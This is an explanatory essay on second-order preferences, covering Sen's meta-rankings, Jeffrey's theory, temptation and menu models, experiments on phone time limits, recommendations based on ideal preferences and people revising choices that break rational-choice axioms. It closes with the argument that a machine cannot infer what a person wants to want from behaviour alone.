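In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen argued that economists expect too much of a single ranking when they use it to represent a person's interests, her welfare and her actual choices, because these can differ. Someone who keeps an inconvenient promise may act against her own welfare, even if we count her sympathy for other people as part of it. Sen called this commitment. He thought that a person who never distinguished between her interests, welfare and choices would be a bit of a fool, however consistent her choices were.

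Sen's remedy was to rank the rankings. Videos, practice and ironing can be put in six orders, and a meta-ranking arranges those orders from best to worst. Dana might enjoy videos most, then practice, then ironing, but think it would be better to be someone who put practice first. A complete meta-ranking would be very large, since even ten activities have 3,628,800 possible orders. Sen did not require a complete one, so Dana can judge one order better than another without having a view about the rest.

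Sen had introduced the idea in *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974), where he applied it to the prisoner's dilemma. In a domestic version of the dilemma, Dana and her neighbour both play music in the evening, either aloud or through headphones. Each would most like to play aloud while the other uses headphones. The next best outcome is for both to use headphones, then for both to play aloud, and the worst is to be the only one in headphones. Each is better off playing aloud whatever the other does, so they both play aloud, even though they would both prefer that they both used headphones.

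Suppose each acted as if she most wanted both of them to use headphones, and wore them as long as she trusted the other to do the same. Both would use headphones, and each would be better off by her actual preferences. Dana therefore has a reason to rank the cooperative preferences above her own. This reason comes from the outcomes, though, so a defender of the flat function can accept it. Dana wishes they both had other preferences only because their evenings would be quieter, so her wish doesn't need an independent source of value. Sen's proposal goes further when Dana ranks one preference order above another because of the kind of person she wants to be.

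*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) develops Sen's suggestion into a procedure for changing one's preferences. (AGM is a standard theory of how to revise beliefs, named after its three founders' initials.) The procedure ranks the individual comparisons within a preference order, as well as whole orders. Suppose Dana prefers videos to practice and practice to ironing, then resolves that even ironing is better than videos. She can't keep all three comparisons, because they form a circle. If she gives up "videos over practice", her new order is practice, ironing, videos. If she gives up "practice over ironing", it is ironing, videos, practice. Her ranking of the comparisons determines which one she drops.

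This ranking is useful because it determines how the list of numbers for activities changes, which the list itself does not do. It also specifies what happens to the rest of a person's preferences when she resolves to change one of them, a practical question that Sen's meta-ranking leaves open.

### Jeffrey's preferences among preferences

In *Preference among Preferences* (1974), Richard Jeffrey kept a single ranking but let it include preferences. In his decision theory, people rank propositions, so Dana can rank both "Dana watches videos tonight" and "Dana prefers videos to practice". She would contradict herself if she preferred each activity to the other, but she can consistently prefer videos to practice while preferring to have the opposite preference.

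In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition is an average over the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely they are. Take the values in the table of four evenings, and suppose that Dana thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she will want videos and watch them, a 9 per cent chance that she will want videos but practise, and a 1 per cent chance that she will want to practise and do so. (These chances are invented too.) Watching is worth 3. Practising is worth

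(9 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 10 = 1.4

Wanting videos is worth about 2.8 by the same method, and wanting to practise is worth 5. Dana therefore prefers watching videos to practising, but would rather want to practise than want videos. One set of numbers can represent this conflict, which is the one Jeffrey set out to describe.

Oddly, the averaging would make practising worth 3.8, more than watching, if the chances of practising reluctantly and willingly were 3 and 7 per cent. Practising would then be good news about her tastes, much as it is when someone practises to prove to herself that she is disciplined. Critics of Jeffrey's theory object that good news is a reason to do something only if doing it helps bring about the good thing. Their objection concerns how people should choose, and it does not affect his point that a person can prefer to have a certain preference.

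### Must a rational person prefer the preferences she has?

The philosopher Alejandro Pérez Carballo thinks Jeffrey's proposal fails for the case that inspired it, Frankfurt's unwilling addict. According to the abstract of his *Rationality & Second-Order Preferences* (2018) on PhilPeople, plausible assumptions imply that a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she has. If so, either an addict who prefers the drug but would prefer not to prefer it is irrational, or Jeffrey has misdescribed him.

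A simple argument for this conclusion, which may differ in detail from Pérez Carballo's own, has three premises:

1. Having a preference matters only because of what it leads a person to choose.
2. From any set of options, she chooses the one that ranks highest on the preferences she has at the time.
3. If she is rational, she judges those choices by her present preferences.

Let u be her present utility function, and let p(A) be the chance that she will face the set of options A. If she had some other ranking, R, she would choose the option c(R, A) from that set. By her present lights, the value of having R is the sum, over all the sets she might face, of

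p(A) × u(c(R, A))

Dana's present ranking selects the option with the highest u from every set, so no other ranking can do better. A ranking that disagrees with hers about some pair of options does worse whenever she has to choose between just those two. If she might ever face that choice, she must strictly prefer the ranking she has. For example, if videos are worth 3 to her and practice is worth 2, a ranking that put practice first would leave her one point worse off every evening.

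The first premise is false for many people. Dana would rather play without longing for her phone, even if she plays for as long either way. Other people may also respond to someone's preferences before she has acted on them. Suppose a shopkeeper cares only about money, but thieves avoid shopkeepers who are known to care about revenge. He has a financial reason to want to care about revenge, although taking revenge would sometimes cost him money.

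The second premise is more defensible, but it changes how the unwilling addict must be described. If he always chooses what he prefers, he prefers the drug. If a craving can overpower him, he may take the drug even though he prefers to abstain. The craving he struggles against would then not be a preference in Hausman's sense, because it does not take into account everything he cares about. This description removes the conflict between his preferences, but it does not explain why he minds having the craving.

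Dana's table is a counterexample to the third premise, which assumes that practising has one value that she can use to judge what she would do with other tastes. In the table, practising is worth 1 to her if she wants videos and 5 if she wants to practise. She can rationally prefer to watch videos tonight and also prefer to have a different taste.

The argument is stronger when it concerns Dana's whole ranking of complete outcomes, not just her taste for videos. If someone changed the utilities she assigns to all four evenings, she would usually make choices that she now thinks are worse. So she can easily wish to lose a taste, but she would rarely have a reason to wish to lose the whole point of view from which she judges her tastes. This is close to Watson's observation that a person can reject one of her values only by relying on others. The argument does not apply to Jeffrey's addict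 as long as the preference he disowns is only part of what he cares about.

### Paying to have fewer options

In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer looked for signs of inner conflict in how people rank menus, the sets of options from which they will choose later. An ordinary utility maximiser values a menu as much as its best option, so removing an option can never help. But people who keep sweets out of the house seem to think that removing an option helps them.

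The model gives each option two numbers. One, u, measures how much the person values the option when she is deciding what to make available, and the other, v, measures how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max (u + v) − max v

where each maximum is over the options on the menu. She chooses the option with the highest u + v. If it is not the most tempting option, she pays a cost of self-control, equal to the difference between the highest v on the menu and the v of what she chooses.

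Suppose that piano has a u of 5 and a v of 0, and that videos have a u of 2 and a v of 2 (invented numbers again):

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Piano and videos | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Videos only | 4 | 2 | 2 |

When both are available, Dana practises, because 5 is more than 4. But she loses 2 points by resisting the videos, so she would give up as much as 2 points to have them out of reach. If the videos became more tempting, she would lose more by resisting them, until their v reached 3. Beyond that she would give in, and the menu with both options would be worth only 2, the same as videos alone.

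The interesting prediction is that she would pay to remove an option she is not going to choose, which a simpler theory of temptation does not predict. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes cases in which a person's preferences shift temporarily. For example, someone plans to stream one episode in her coffee break, watches it, and then prefers to watch another. If she foresees the shift, she will pay to prevent it. But someone who knows that she will practise in any case has nothing to prevent, so she should pay nothing.

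An economist would therefore have to observe what Dana does later, as well as how she ranks the menus. Suppose she loses no utility by resisting, but thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that she will practise when both options are available. The menu is then worth 5/3 + 4/3 = 3, the same value that Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives. The two accounts differ in what she does later, since in theirs she always practises.

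Their model has two functions, but neither represents a preference about a preference. The number v represents how hard the videos are to resist, and Dana may have no opinion about whether she ought to find them hard to resist. She could pay to remove them because resisting is tiring, as someone might pay to move away from a noisy road. Her choices also fit a flat function whose outcomes include the menu, with practising worth 3 when videos are available and 5 when they aren't.

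### Valuing a choice for the preference it reveals

*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) starts with a wife who is upset that her husband has not washed the dishes. He asks why she didn't just tell him to, and she replies that he should want to do it. If he washed them on request, she would have clean dishes but no sign that he preferred washing them to leaving them. In the model, an evaluator, who can be the person choosing or someone else, values a choice partly for its outcome and partly because it reveals that the person preferred this option to all the others available.

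An earlier version of the work, *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2024), isolates the second part by leaving out any preference about outcomes. It treats a choice as a pair (x, A), where A is the menu and x is the option chosen from it. Along with the standard axioms of expected utility, it uses an axiom called Relativity, which requires that for any two menus, some choice from the first is exactly as good as some choice from the second. The idea is that people can choose well from a bad menu and badly from a good one. For example, throwing away $10 is foolish, unless the only alternative is to throw away $100. If every choice from one menu were better than every choice from another, the evaluator would care about what was on the menus and not about the choosing.

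The axioms imply that the value of a choice has the form

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Here v represents the preference that the evaluator thinks ideal, and r(A) is a reference option on the menu, against which she judges the choice. A choice from a menu with only one option always scores zero, because it reveals no preference.

The reference option determines whether choosing brings guilt or pride. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Dana's ideal gives practice 4 and videos 1. If she judges herself against the best option available, practising when she could have watched scores 4 − 4 = 0, and watching scores 1 − 4 = −3. She can feel guilt but not pride, so having a choice can only hurt her. If she judges herself against the worst option, practising scores 4 − 1 = 3 and watching scores 1 − 1 = 0. She can feel pride but not guilt, and she would rather have the videos available so that she can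 turn them down. Both versions of Dana have the same ideal, but one would remove the videos and the other would keep them. Whether someone pays to remove a temptation is therefore an unreliable sign of their meta-preferences.

The 2026 model includes outcomes again, and its axioms separate the evaluator's preference about outcomes from her second-order preference. A simple additive version shows how this could work. Suppose that videos are worth 5 to Dana as an outcome and practice is worth 3, and that she is the version who feels only guilt. When both are available, watching is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and practising is worth 3 + 0 = 3, so she practises. When only the videos are available, the evening is worth 5, because she can watch them without having chosen them over the piano. The videos are therefore the better outcome for her, even though practising is the better choice when she has both options.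 Evenings with one option show how much she values the outcomes, and the difference between those values and the values of her free choices shows how much she cares about what she prefers.

This is an advance on Gul and Pesendorfer for the question of levels, because the model contains something that is about preferences. However, in the 2024 paper, "preferring a preference" means preferring to *behave* as if one had it. Ji distinguishes this from a desire about one's state of mind, such as that of a killer who has decided not to kill but still wishes he did not want to. Dana's wish to play without longing for her phone is a desire about her state of mind. If she practises with videos available, the model gives her choice the same score whether or not she longs for them.

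### What would show a real hierarchy

Jeffrey's theory and both menu models can put everything into one ranking, so the existence of a utility function doesn't settle whether Dana's preferences have levels. That depends on whether the function has to include her tastes, and whether part of it takes her other preferences as input.

A choice between two remedies could answer the first of these questions. Suppose someone offers Dana either a lock that keeps the videos off her phone every evening or a pill that removes her taste for them but leaves them available. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, both raise the value of her evening from 3 to 5, the lock by removing the videos and the pill by reducing their v to zero. If she only minds the effort of resisting, she should be indifferent between them. If she would pay more for the pill, and the two are equally safe, lasting and convenient, then she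 cares about the taste itself. A utility function defined only over activities and menus would then leave out something she values.

But a flat function with her taste as an extra input would also fit that choice. To distinguish it from a hierarchy, an economist has to observe what happens when something changes. Suppose a new game appears on Dana's phone, and she is soon as drawn to it as she is to the videos. The flat function has no number for a taste for the game, and the economist could add any number he liked. But if Dana has a general preference not to be drawn to things she thinks worthless, he can predict that she will want to lose this taste too, once she judges the game worthless.

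The same general preference implies how her attitudes should change together. If she came to think the videos worthwhile, her wish to lose the taste should fade, even if the taste stayed as strong. If the videos became funnier but no more worthwhile, the wish should remain, although she might be less willing to act on it. With separate numbers for each taste, any of these changes could happen, but we would have no reason to expect them together.

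A defender of the flat function could add Dana's general preference to it as a rule. The result would still be a single utility function, but one part of it would evaluate her other preferences and determine how her attitudes towards them change. That is a hierarchy in the sense that matters here, even if the higher-level preference is weak and often outweighed.

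## How can we find out what people want to want?

Researchers can't yet offer Dana a pill that removes her taste for videos, so they have to rely on other signs of what she wants to want. Steiner gives three signs that a smoker wants to quit: he would take a pill to stop, he talks and feels a certain way, or he would edit an AI's code to leave smoking out of his preferences. Steiner thinks preferences are only patterns that people use to predict and describe one another. If so, there may be no further fact about the smoker that settles which sign is right when they conflict.

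The signs can conflict. Someone who complains about a habit may still refuse the pill. One smoker would take the pill but never talks about quitting, because all his friends smoke. A man who wants to quit by his own effort might refuse the pill and still edit the code. Someone else might take the pill but leave the code alone, because he doesn't want a machine deciding what to keep from him.

Each sign can also mislead. Steiner's pill stops the smoking, so a man who loves his craving might take it just to protect his lungs. A pill that removed the craving but left him free to smoke would reveal more about what he wants to want. Editing the code is the sign closest to what a designer of a learning system needs to know, since it concerns how a machine should treat the smoker's wants. But he might delete smoking from the list only because he fears his insurer will see it.

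In practice, researchers ask people directly, see whether they will pay to limit their own options, let them revise choices that break their own rules, or have them choose for a later day.

### Where to look for conflicts

One account from psychology predicts when people's wants will conflict with what they want to want. It treats first-order preferences as reflexive, meaning that they move a person to act without deliberation, and second-order preferences as reflective, meaning that they take her values and beliefs into account. When a conflict concerns only her own life, the first-order preference is usually for immediate satisfaction and the second-order preference for a long-term goal. When it involves other people, the first-order preference tends to be selfish.

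Reflexes can be complex habits that began for a reason. A workaholic may have started working long hours because he valued hard work, and now does it automatically, even on evenings when he thinks he should be at home. The account therefore suggests looking for conflict wherever a habit has outlasted its original reason, as well as where there is an obvious temptation.

However, the account merges two distinctions: whether a preference is carefully considered, and whether it is about another preference. Dana can decide after careful thought that she prefers practice to videos tonight, which is a reflective preference about activities. She can also feel a sudden, unconsidered shame at liking videos, learned from a parent who sneered at television, and immediately wish she didn't like them. So a method that detects careful thought, such as giving people more time to answer, doesn't necessarily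 detect second-order preferences.

### Asking directly

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 survey of 1,933 American adults. Respondents said whether they had used their smartphones too much, too little or about the right amount over the past three weeks, and by how much they would ideally have changed their use. About 42 per cent wanted no change, and about 40 per cent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

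These answers are about how much people use their phones. Someone can think she spends too long on her phone without wishing she enjoyed it less, just as someone can think he spends too much on restaurants and still be glad he likes good food.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article they asked, "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They then trained models to predict a person's answers to both questions for ten of the articles. The models based their predictions on how inclined that person was to read the other 42 now or save them for later.

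In the main experiment, 6,488 new people responded to the same 42 posts, and each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Some got the post that the models predicted they would actually most want to read, others got the post that the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, and the rest got a random post. For example, the ideal-preference system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference system was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

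The researchers compared the two systems using the 2,504 people for whom they picked different articles. Apart from the first row, the figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
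| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the recommended article, including people who had not chosen it, so the difference in ratings is not due only to who chose to read it. People who got the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about 19 per cent more per month for the service.

This is good evidence that the two questions measure different things and that a machine can learn the difference from fairly little data, but it is weaker evidence that people were right about their ideals. People chose between the article they were supposed to want ideally and a random one of the ten, and 60 per cent preferred the random one. The ratings might also share a bias with the original question. Someone who calls finance tips ideal because they sound respectable may say for the same reason that reading them left her better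 off. And each person read only one article, so the experiment can't show whether people would still be glad of such recommendations after a month.

Social media companies mostly rely on what people do. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues argue that platforms use engagement to measure interest because it is easy to measure, and so in effect treat it as people's values (Stanford University, 2026). Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They compared the ranking with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm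 chose.

When Milli and colleagues tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have reinforced views that users already held. The reduction in hostility was not guaranteed, because the researchers had thought people might still prefer divisive content after reflecting on it.

The audit shows that what people engage with differs from what they say they want to see, but it doesn't show a conflict between levels of preference. A user who asks for fewer angry tweets may dislike being angry and have no opinion about her tendency to click on them. To learn whether she has a meta-preference, the researchers would have had to ask whether she wished such tweets did not attract her.

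### A wish or a belief about what is good

Even that question might not get the right kind of answer. The forum post *Stanovich on CEV* (coherent extrapolated volition) quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich on second-order preferences. A commenter on the post asks how to tell "I would prefer to prefer not to smoke" from "It is good to think that smoking is bad". A smoker might not know which he means.

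Another commenter suggests asking whether smoking is bad. The answer would help us decide whether the smoker should have the wish, but it would not show whether he has it.

It is more informative to ask what someone would give up to change a desire. If Dana sincerely believes that a taste for short videos is unhealthy but doesn't want to lose hers, she should be unwilling to give up anything to lose it. An interviewer could ask whether she would give up videos for a month if she knew that this would weaken her taste for them. The question has to mention the weaker taste, because she might give up videos for a month just to sleep better.

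Stanovich's example shows why the strength of a wish matters. John smokes but would prefer not to want to smoke. Asked to compare the two, he might find that he cares more about this wish or more about smoking. Stanovich calls this comparison a third-order judgement. If John cares more about the wish, he has more reason to join a programme for quitting or stay out of smoky bars. If he cares more about smoking, he may do nothing, and the wish may fade. A questionnaire that recorded only "wishes he did not want to smoke" would give the same result in both cases.

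Stanovich also suggests that conflict between levels of preference makes first-order preferences less stable, so a person's choices depend more on context and break the axioms of rational choice more often. Inconsistent choices could then be a sign of inner conflict, but a weak one, since people are also inconsistent when they are tired, confused or indifferent.

### Paying for limits

A person who pays to restrict herself has at least given something up to act on her wish. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) gives the full account of the experiment behind the 2020 survey. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits. When someone reached a limit, the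 app she had limited stopped working, and in most cases she could not override the block immediately.

Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 89 per cent of those given the option did, and 78 per cent still had limits that constrained them in the final weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, or 20 cents a day. Phones already come with free time limits, but those are easy to override.

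The researchers also tested whether using the apps is habit-forming. They paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and the group's use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than people who had not been paid, and in the next three weeks for 12 minutes less. Combining both results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31 per cent, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

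Like a time limit, the lock on Dana's phone shows which of her desires she wants to act on tomorrow and that she expects to need help, but not whether she wants to stop feeling drawn to the videos.

The evidence on habits suggests a more direct way to study the taste itself. If a month of limits would weaken Dana's desire for videos, a researcher could tell her so and see whether she would then pay more for the limits. But she might understand this and still not act on it. Participants in the experiment correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect on their use. Yet those who knew that payments were coming barely cut back beforehand, though doing so would have made the later cuts easier. Their response was about 12 per cent of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits. A person may therefore care about her tastes even if she does nothing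 to change them.

Demand for limits can also mislead when people want to please the experimenter or misunderstand an unfamiliar offer. Allcott and colleagues think this is less likely in their experiment because people kept their limits for weeks, and those who used them more also tended to report more trouble with their phones. That seems right, but the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and the researchers expect the limits would have had less effect without this help.

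The opposite error is possible too. Someone who overestimates her willpower will not pay for a limit she would benefit from. Participants without limits or payments made this mistake only slightly, underestimating their future use by about 6 minutes a day. Someone who takes pride in resisting might also refuse a limit, even if she strongly disapproves of her taste.

The figure of 20 cents a day may be a poor guide to what Dana would pay. Allcott and colleagues point out that their participants chose to take part and were not representative of American adults, and short videos have become much more popular since 2020.

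### Choosing for a later day

The limits took effect the next day, so people setting them were also choosing for their future selves. Khambatta and colleagues used a similar choice when they asked whether people would save an article for later. Such choices are useful because temptation is weaker when people choose in advance. On Sunday, Dana can decide about Thursday's practice before she is tired from a long day and holding her phone.

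But it is easy to make virtuous choices for your future self. Dana can add a three-hour documentary to her list and then ignore it, so the choice isn't much evidence of what she wants to want unless it binds her or makes her give something up. Choosing in advance also leaves her with less information, even though it reduces temptation. On Sunday, she does not know that a friend will be in hospital on Thursday and that an hour of silly videos will be exactly what she needs.

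When Dana makes a binding choice well in advance, she is usually choosing what she will do, and ordinary impatience can explain why she changes her mind. A researcher could instead let her choose what she will be in the mood for. Suppose she will practise on Thursday whatever happens, and can choose between two equally pleasant walks beforehand. One usually makes her eager to play, and the other leaves her longing for her phone. If she chooses the first walk, and it won't make her play any better, she probably cares about what she wants while she plays.

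### Revising a choice after seeing the conflict

The decision theorist Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that in reversing one of his own preferences, he had "corrected an error". He thought preferences, though subjective, could be mistaken in a subtle sense. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) turned this idea into an experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. If someone wants her choices to follow a rule, breaks the rule, and changes her choice when she sees the conflict, her original choice was a mistake by her own standards.

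In one experiment, researchers tested 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, on six axioms of rational choice. One was transitivity. Another requires that a person who picks an option from three also picks it when one of the other two is removed. For each axiom, participants decided whether to have a choice made for them according to the axiom or to make that choice themselves. Their pay might depend on this decision, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Their decisions revealed a kind of meta-preference, a preference about what their own preferences should be like.

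Participants then made 33 choices among gambles that the researchers had picked to tempt them to break the axioms. Afterwards, they saw each conflict on a screen and could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both or change nothing. To check whether people would simply agree to any rule, the researchers included six "control axioms" that prescribed the opposite, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A.

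About 85 per cent of participants accepted each standard axiom, and about 10 per cent accepted each reversed one. Yet people who accepted an axiom broke it about as often as people who did not. The results below show what participants did about conflicts between their choices and the axioms they accepted. They also include a follow-up with 500 people online, which tested only the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble should not change that preference.

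| Rule that people had accepted and then broken | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed their choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard axioms, laboratory | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Six reversed axioms, laboratory | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Reversed independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both or made changes that left a conflict.)

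In the laboratory, people sided with the standard axioms more often than with the reversed ones, which suggests that they were not just following whatever the screen suggested. The online results are more worrying, because people changed their choices to fit a deliberately senseless rule as often as to fit the sensible one. Independence is the hardest axiom to understand, so many participants may not have known what they were agreeing to. Fatigue may also explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In a version where people paid a dollar to make their own choices, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

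Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) limit the conclusion further in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They reanalysed the original data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the six axioms, but found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of them, transitivity and the rule about removing an option. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complex axioms even when someone points them out.

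Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the axioms look too attractive. Almost any rule seems wise next to its senseless opposite, and telling people their choices are "inconsistent" with a rule hints at which of the two they should change. So they left out the reversed axioms, called the standard ones "choice assistants", and had people review all their relevant choices, including those that broke no axiom. They also displayed the gambles so that people could more easily see why someone might want to break an axiom.

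In one of their examples, the first of two gambles pays slightly more on average. Both have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30 and otherwise pay €9 or nothing, but the first pays nothing 38 per cent of the time and the second 42 per cent. However, the same random number determines both payoffs, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the first pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who would hate to miss out in that way might deliberately choose the second.

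With these changes, the share of the 237 participants who accepted an axiom ranged from about 40 to 83 per cent. Of the violations the researchers could clearly classify, about 70 per cent were intentional and the rest were mistakes. They counted a violation as intentional if the person still broke the axiom after reviewing her choices and did not want to follow it. Nielsen and Rehbeck had let people revise their choices only if they had accepted an axiom and then broken it, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. But the difference is large enough to suggest that what people endorse on reflection depends a good deal on how they are prompted.

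The same would be true of Dana. An app could show her rule, "no videos before nine", beside a log of the evenings she broke it. If the app displays "You broke your rule 11 times", she will probably see those evenings as the mistake. If it also reminds her that she spent four of them laughing with her sister, she might change the rule. A fair test would show her both what the rule protects and what it makes her miss, and would include evenings when she kept it and regretted it.

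### Whose idea of the good?

Observers have to interpret these signs, and they have values of their own. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) asks readers to imagine Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. Philosophers have usually explained this intuition by saying that Sandra herself rejects the craving.

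Knobe then reverses the case. Sandra feels a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it, because her friends all use the drug and she wants to fit in. People tend to regard the aversion as part of her true self even though she rejects it, which suggests that rejecting a desire isn't what makes it seem alien. According to Knobe, research in experimental philosophy shows that people generally think the true self is whatever draws a person towards what is good, and observers judge what is good by their own values.

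To remove this influence, Knobe describes a student torn between two subjects, neither obviously better. She stays up at night reading about subject A, but whenever she reflects on the choice, she concludes that she should study B. Knobe reports that most people see her unreflective desire for A as more truly hers. Theories based on reflective endorsement would predict the opposite.

These findings are about how observers judge a person, so they don't show that second-order desires are unreal or unimportant. Sandra may badly want to lose her aversion to heroin even if nobody else thinks the wish reflects who she is. But they are a warning for anyone who measures meta-preferences. If a company hires people to read users' diaries and label what each user "really" wants, and they mark Dana's wish to practise the piano as real and her taste for videos as a lapse, the labels may reflect only their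 own approval of playing the piano.

Most of the standard examples involve people who wish to lose tastes that researchers also tend to disapprove of, such as smokers, addicts and people who scroll too much. A method that merely detected respectable desires would therefore appear to work. To test a method, researchers need cases where what people want to want differs from what seems respectable. For example, a pianist might practise compulsively every night and wish she could enjoy an hour of silly videos with her children. If researchers use a method and conclude that both she and Dana really want to practise, the method is probably measuring how respectable piano practice is.

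## Why can a system not read the levels off behaviour?

Every method in the last section needs somebody to ask Dana a question or offer her an unusual choice. There is a proof that a machine can't work out what she wants, and which of her wants she would rather not have, from a company's records of her evenings alone, however many years they cover. Someone must also give it assumptions that the records do not contain.

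### One record, many explanations

A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and how she acts on it, and nobody can observe either directly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent her wants by a reward function, R, and everything between wanting and acting by a "planner", p, which includes her skill, her forgetfulness and all her biases. The planner turns R into a policy, π, which specifies what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if p(R) = π.

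In their argument, the machine already knows Dana's whole policy, π. It can predict everything she will do, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her, but it still cannot tell what she wants. Any reward function, even one that gives her a point for every unwashed dish, can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. Every such pair fits her behaviour perfectly, so her behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

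Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward does no harm because the best option stays the same, and researchers can narrow down what a perfectly rational person wants by watching her in more settings. But if they don't know how irrational a person is, watching her in more settings may not help. This uncertainty can also lead to large losses, because whatever a machine does on Dana's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

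Of course, nobody would believe in a planner that ignores what a person wants. The usual way to exclude silly hypotheses is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that the razor fails here too:

1. Any pair that fits Dana's behaviour can generate her policy, because a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
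2. A programmer can turn the policy into a silly pair with a few extra lines. One such pair combines the planner that always produces π with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives Dana one point for whatever she in fact does and nothing for anything else, and adds a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward. These pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Suppose someone found the correct pair. Reversing the sign of every reward, and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity cannot distinguish what Dana wants from its exact opposite.

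The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program. But they would have to know the correct pair to design it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the correct pair is more complex than the silly ones, so the razor would count against it. A correct planner would have to contain the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The silly pairs contain no such details, and in the two described above, Dana never makes a mistake. Even if the correct pair is as simple as its rivals, the razor could not choose between them.

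So a machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Standard methods already make such an assumption when they treat people as noisily rational. The theorem shows that this assumption doesn't come from the data, though it may still be a good one.

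### Dana's seventy per cent

Suppose Dana watches videos on 70 per cent of evenings and practises on the others. (This figure and the others in the example are invented.) If she is noisily rational, the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

But at least three different people would produce the same record:

| | What she prefers | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
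| Noisy Dana | Videos, by 0.85 | Usually picks what she prefers |
| Contrary Dana | Piano, by 0.85 | Usually picks what she does not prefer |
| Biased Dana | Piano, by 1 | Usually picks what she prefers, but a bias adds 1.85 to the videos |

For biased Dana, the videos come out ahead by 1.85 − 1 = 0.85, as they do for noisy Dana. A machine designed to help noisy Dana would find her better videos. The same help would be bad for the other two, who would rather be playing.

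Even a cleverly chosen evening would not settle the matter. Suppose that whenever Dana leaves her phone in another room, she practises 73 per cent of the time. This fits biased Dana if the bias works only when the phone is within reach, because a preference of 1 for the piano gives odds of e to 1, or 73 per cent. It also fits noisy Dana if fetching the phone is a nuisance worth 1.85 points, since the piano is then ahead by 1. It even fits contrary Dana if a walk to the next room makes the videos 1.85 points *more* attractive. Most people would rightly reject that last explanation immediately, but they would do so because of what they know about people, not because of anything in the record.

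None of the three accounts contains Dana's wish not to want the videos. Biased Dana comes closest, but her 1.85 only describes how she chooses. The same number would fit a woman who was happy to be so easily distracted. We could add another number for the strength of the wish, but if the wish doesn't affect what she does, every value of that number fits her behaviour equally well, and by Occam's razor we would set it to zero.

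If the wish does change what she does, it leaves some trace in the record, such as a lock on her phone. But the machine would again need an assumption about why people buy locks.

### Errors that do not average out

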